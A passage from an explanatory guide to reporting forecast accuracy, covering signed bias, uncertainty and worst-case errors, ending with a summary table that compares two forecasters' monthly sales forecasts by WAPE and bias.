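Neither EPIFORGE nor the list by Hewamalage and colleagues specifically includes signed bias, but it is the quickest way to notice a forecast like B's. It should be reported in units as well as percentages. The slow product makes A's average signed percentage error +18.9%, even though A's forecasts were 13 units too low in total.

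The forecaster should report uncertainty about both the future value and the accuracy score. A prediction interval, along with a record of how often past intervals contained the outcome, can express uncertainty about the future value. A confidence band is suitable for the accuracy score. If there are too few cases to estimate either uncertainty, the forecaster should say so.

Finally, a report of the worst case should give the series, date, horizon, forecast and actual value, and the cause if known. A maximum APE of 50% makes A look unreliable, but a reader who knows that A forecast three sales and the shop made two can dismiss the error.

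For A and B, the whole report would fit in a short table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Units sold per month, two products, one to three months ahead |
| Origin | One, at the end of June; both forecasters had the same data |
| Main measure | WAPE, because an error of one unit costs about the same for either product |
| Zeros and missing forecasts | None |
| Benchmark | Last observed sales, repeated: WAPE 48.8% |
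| WAPE at one, two and three months | A: 2.9%, 3.9%, 5.3%; B: 14.7%, 19.6%, 24.9% |
| Cases | Two at each horizon, all from one origin |
| Signed bias | A: 13 units too low in total (slow +4, fast −17); B: 101 too low (slow −1, fast −100) |
| Uncertainty | Not estimated; too few cases for a test or a confidence band |
| Largest miss in units | Fast product, three months ahead, 220 sold: A forecast 210, B forecast 165 |
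| Largest miss in percent | A: 50%, slow product, one month ahead, forecast 3, sold 2; B: 25%, the same case as its largest miss in units |
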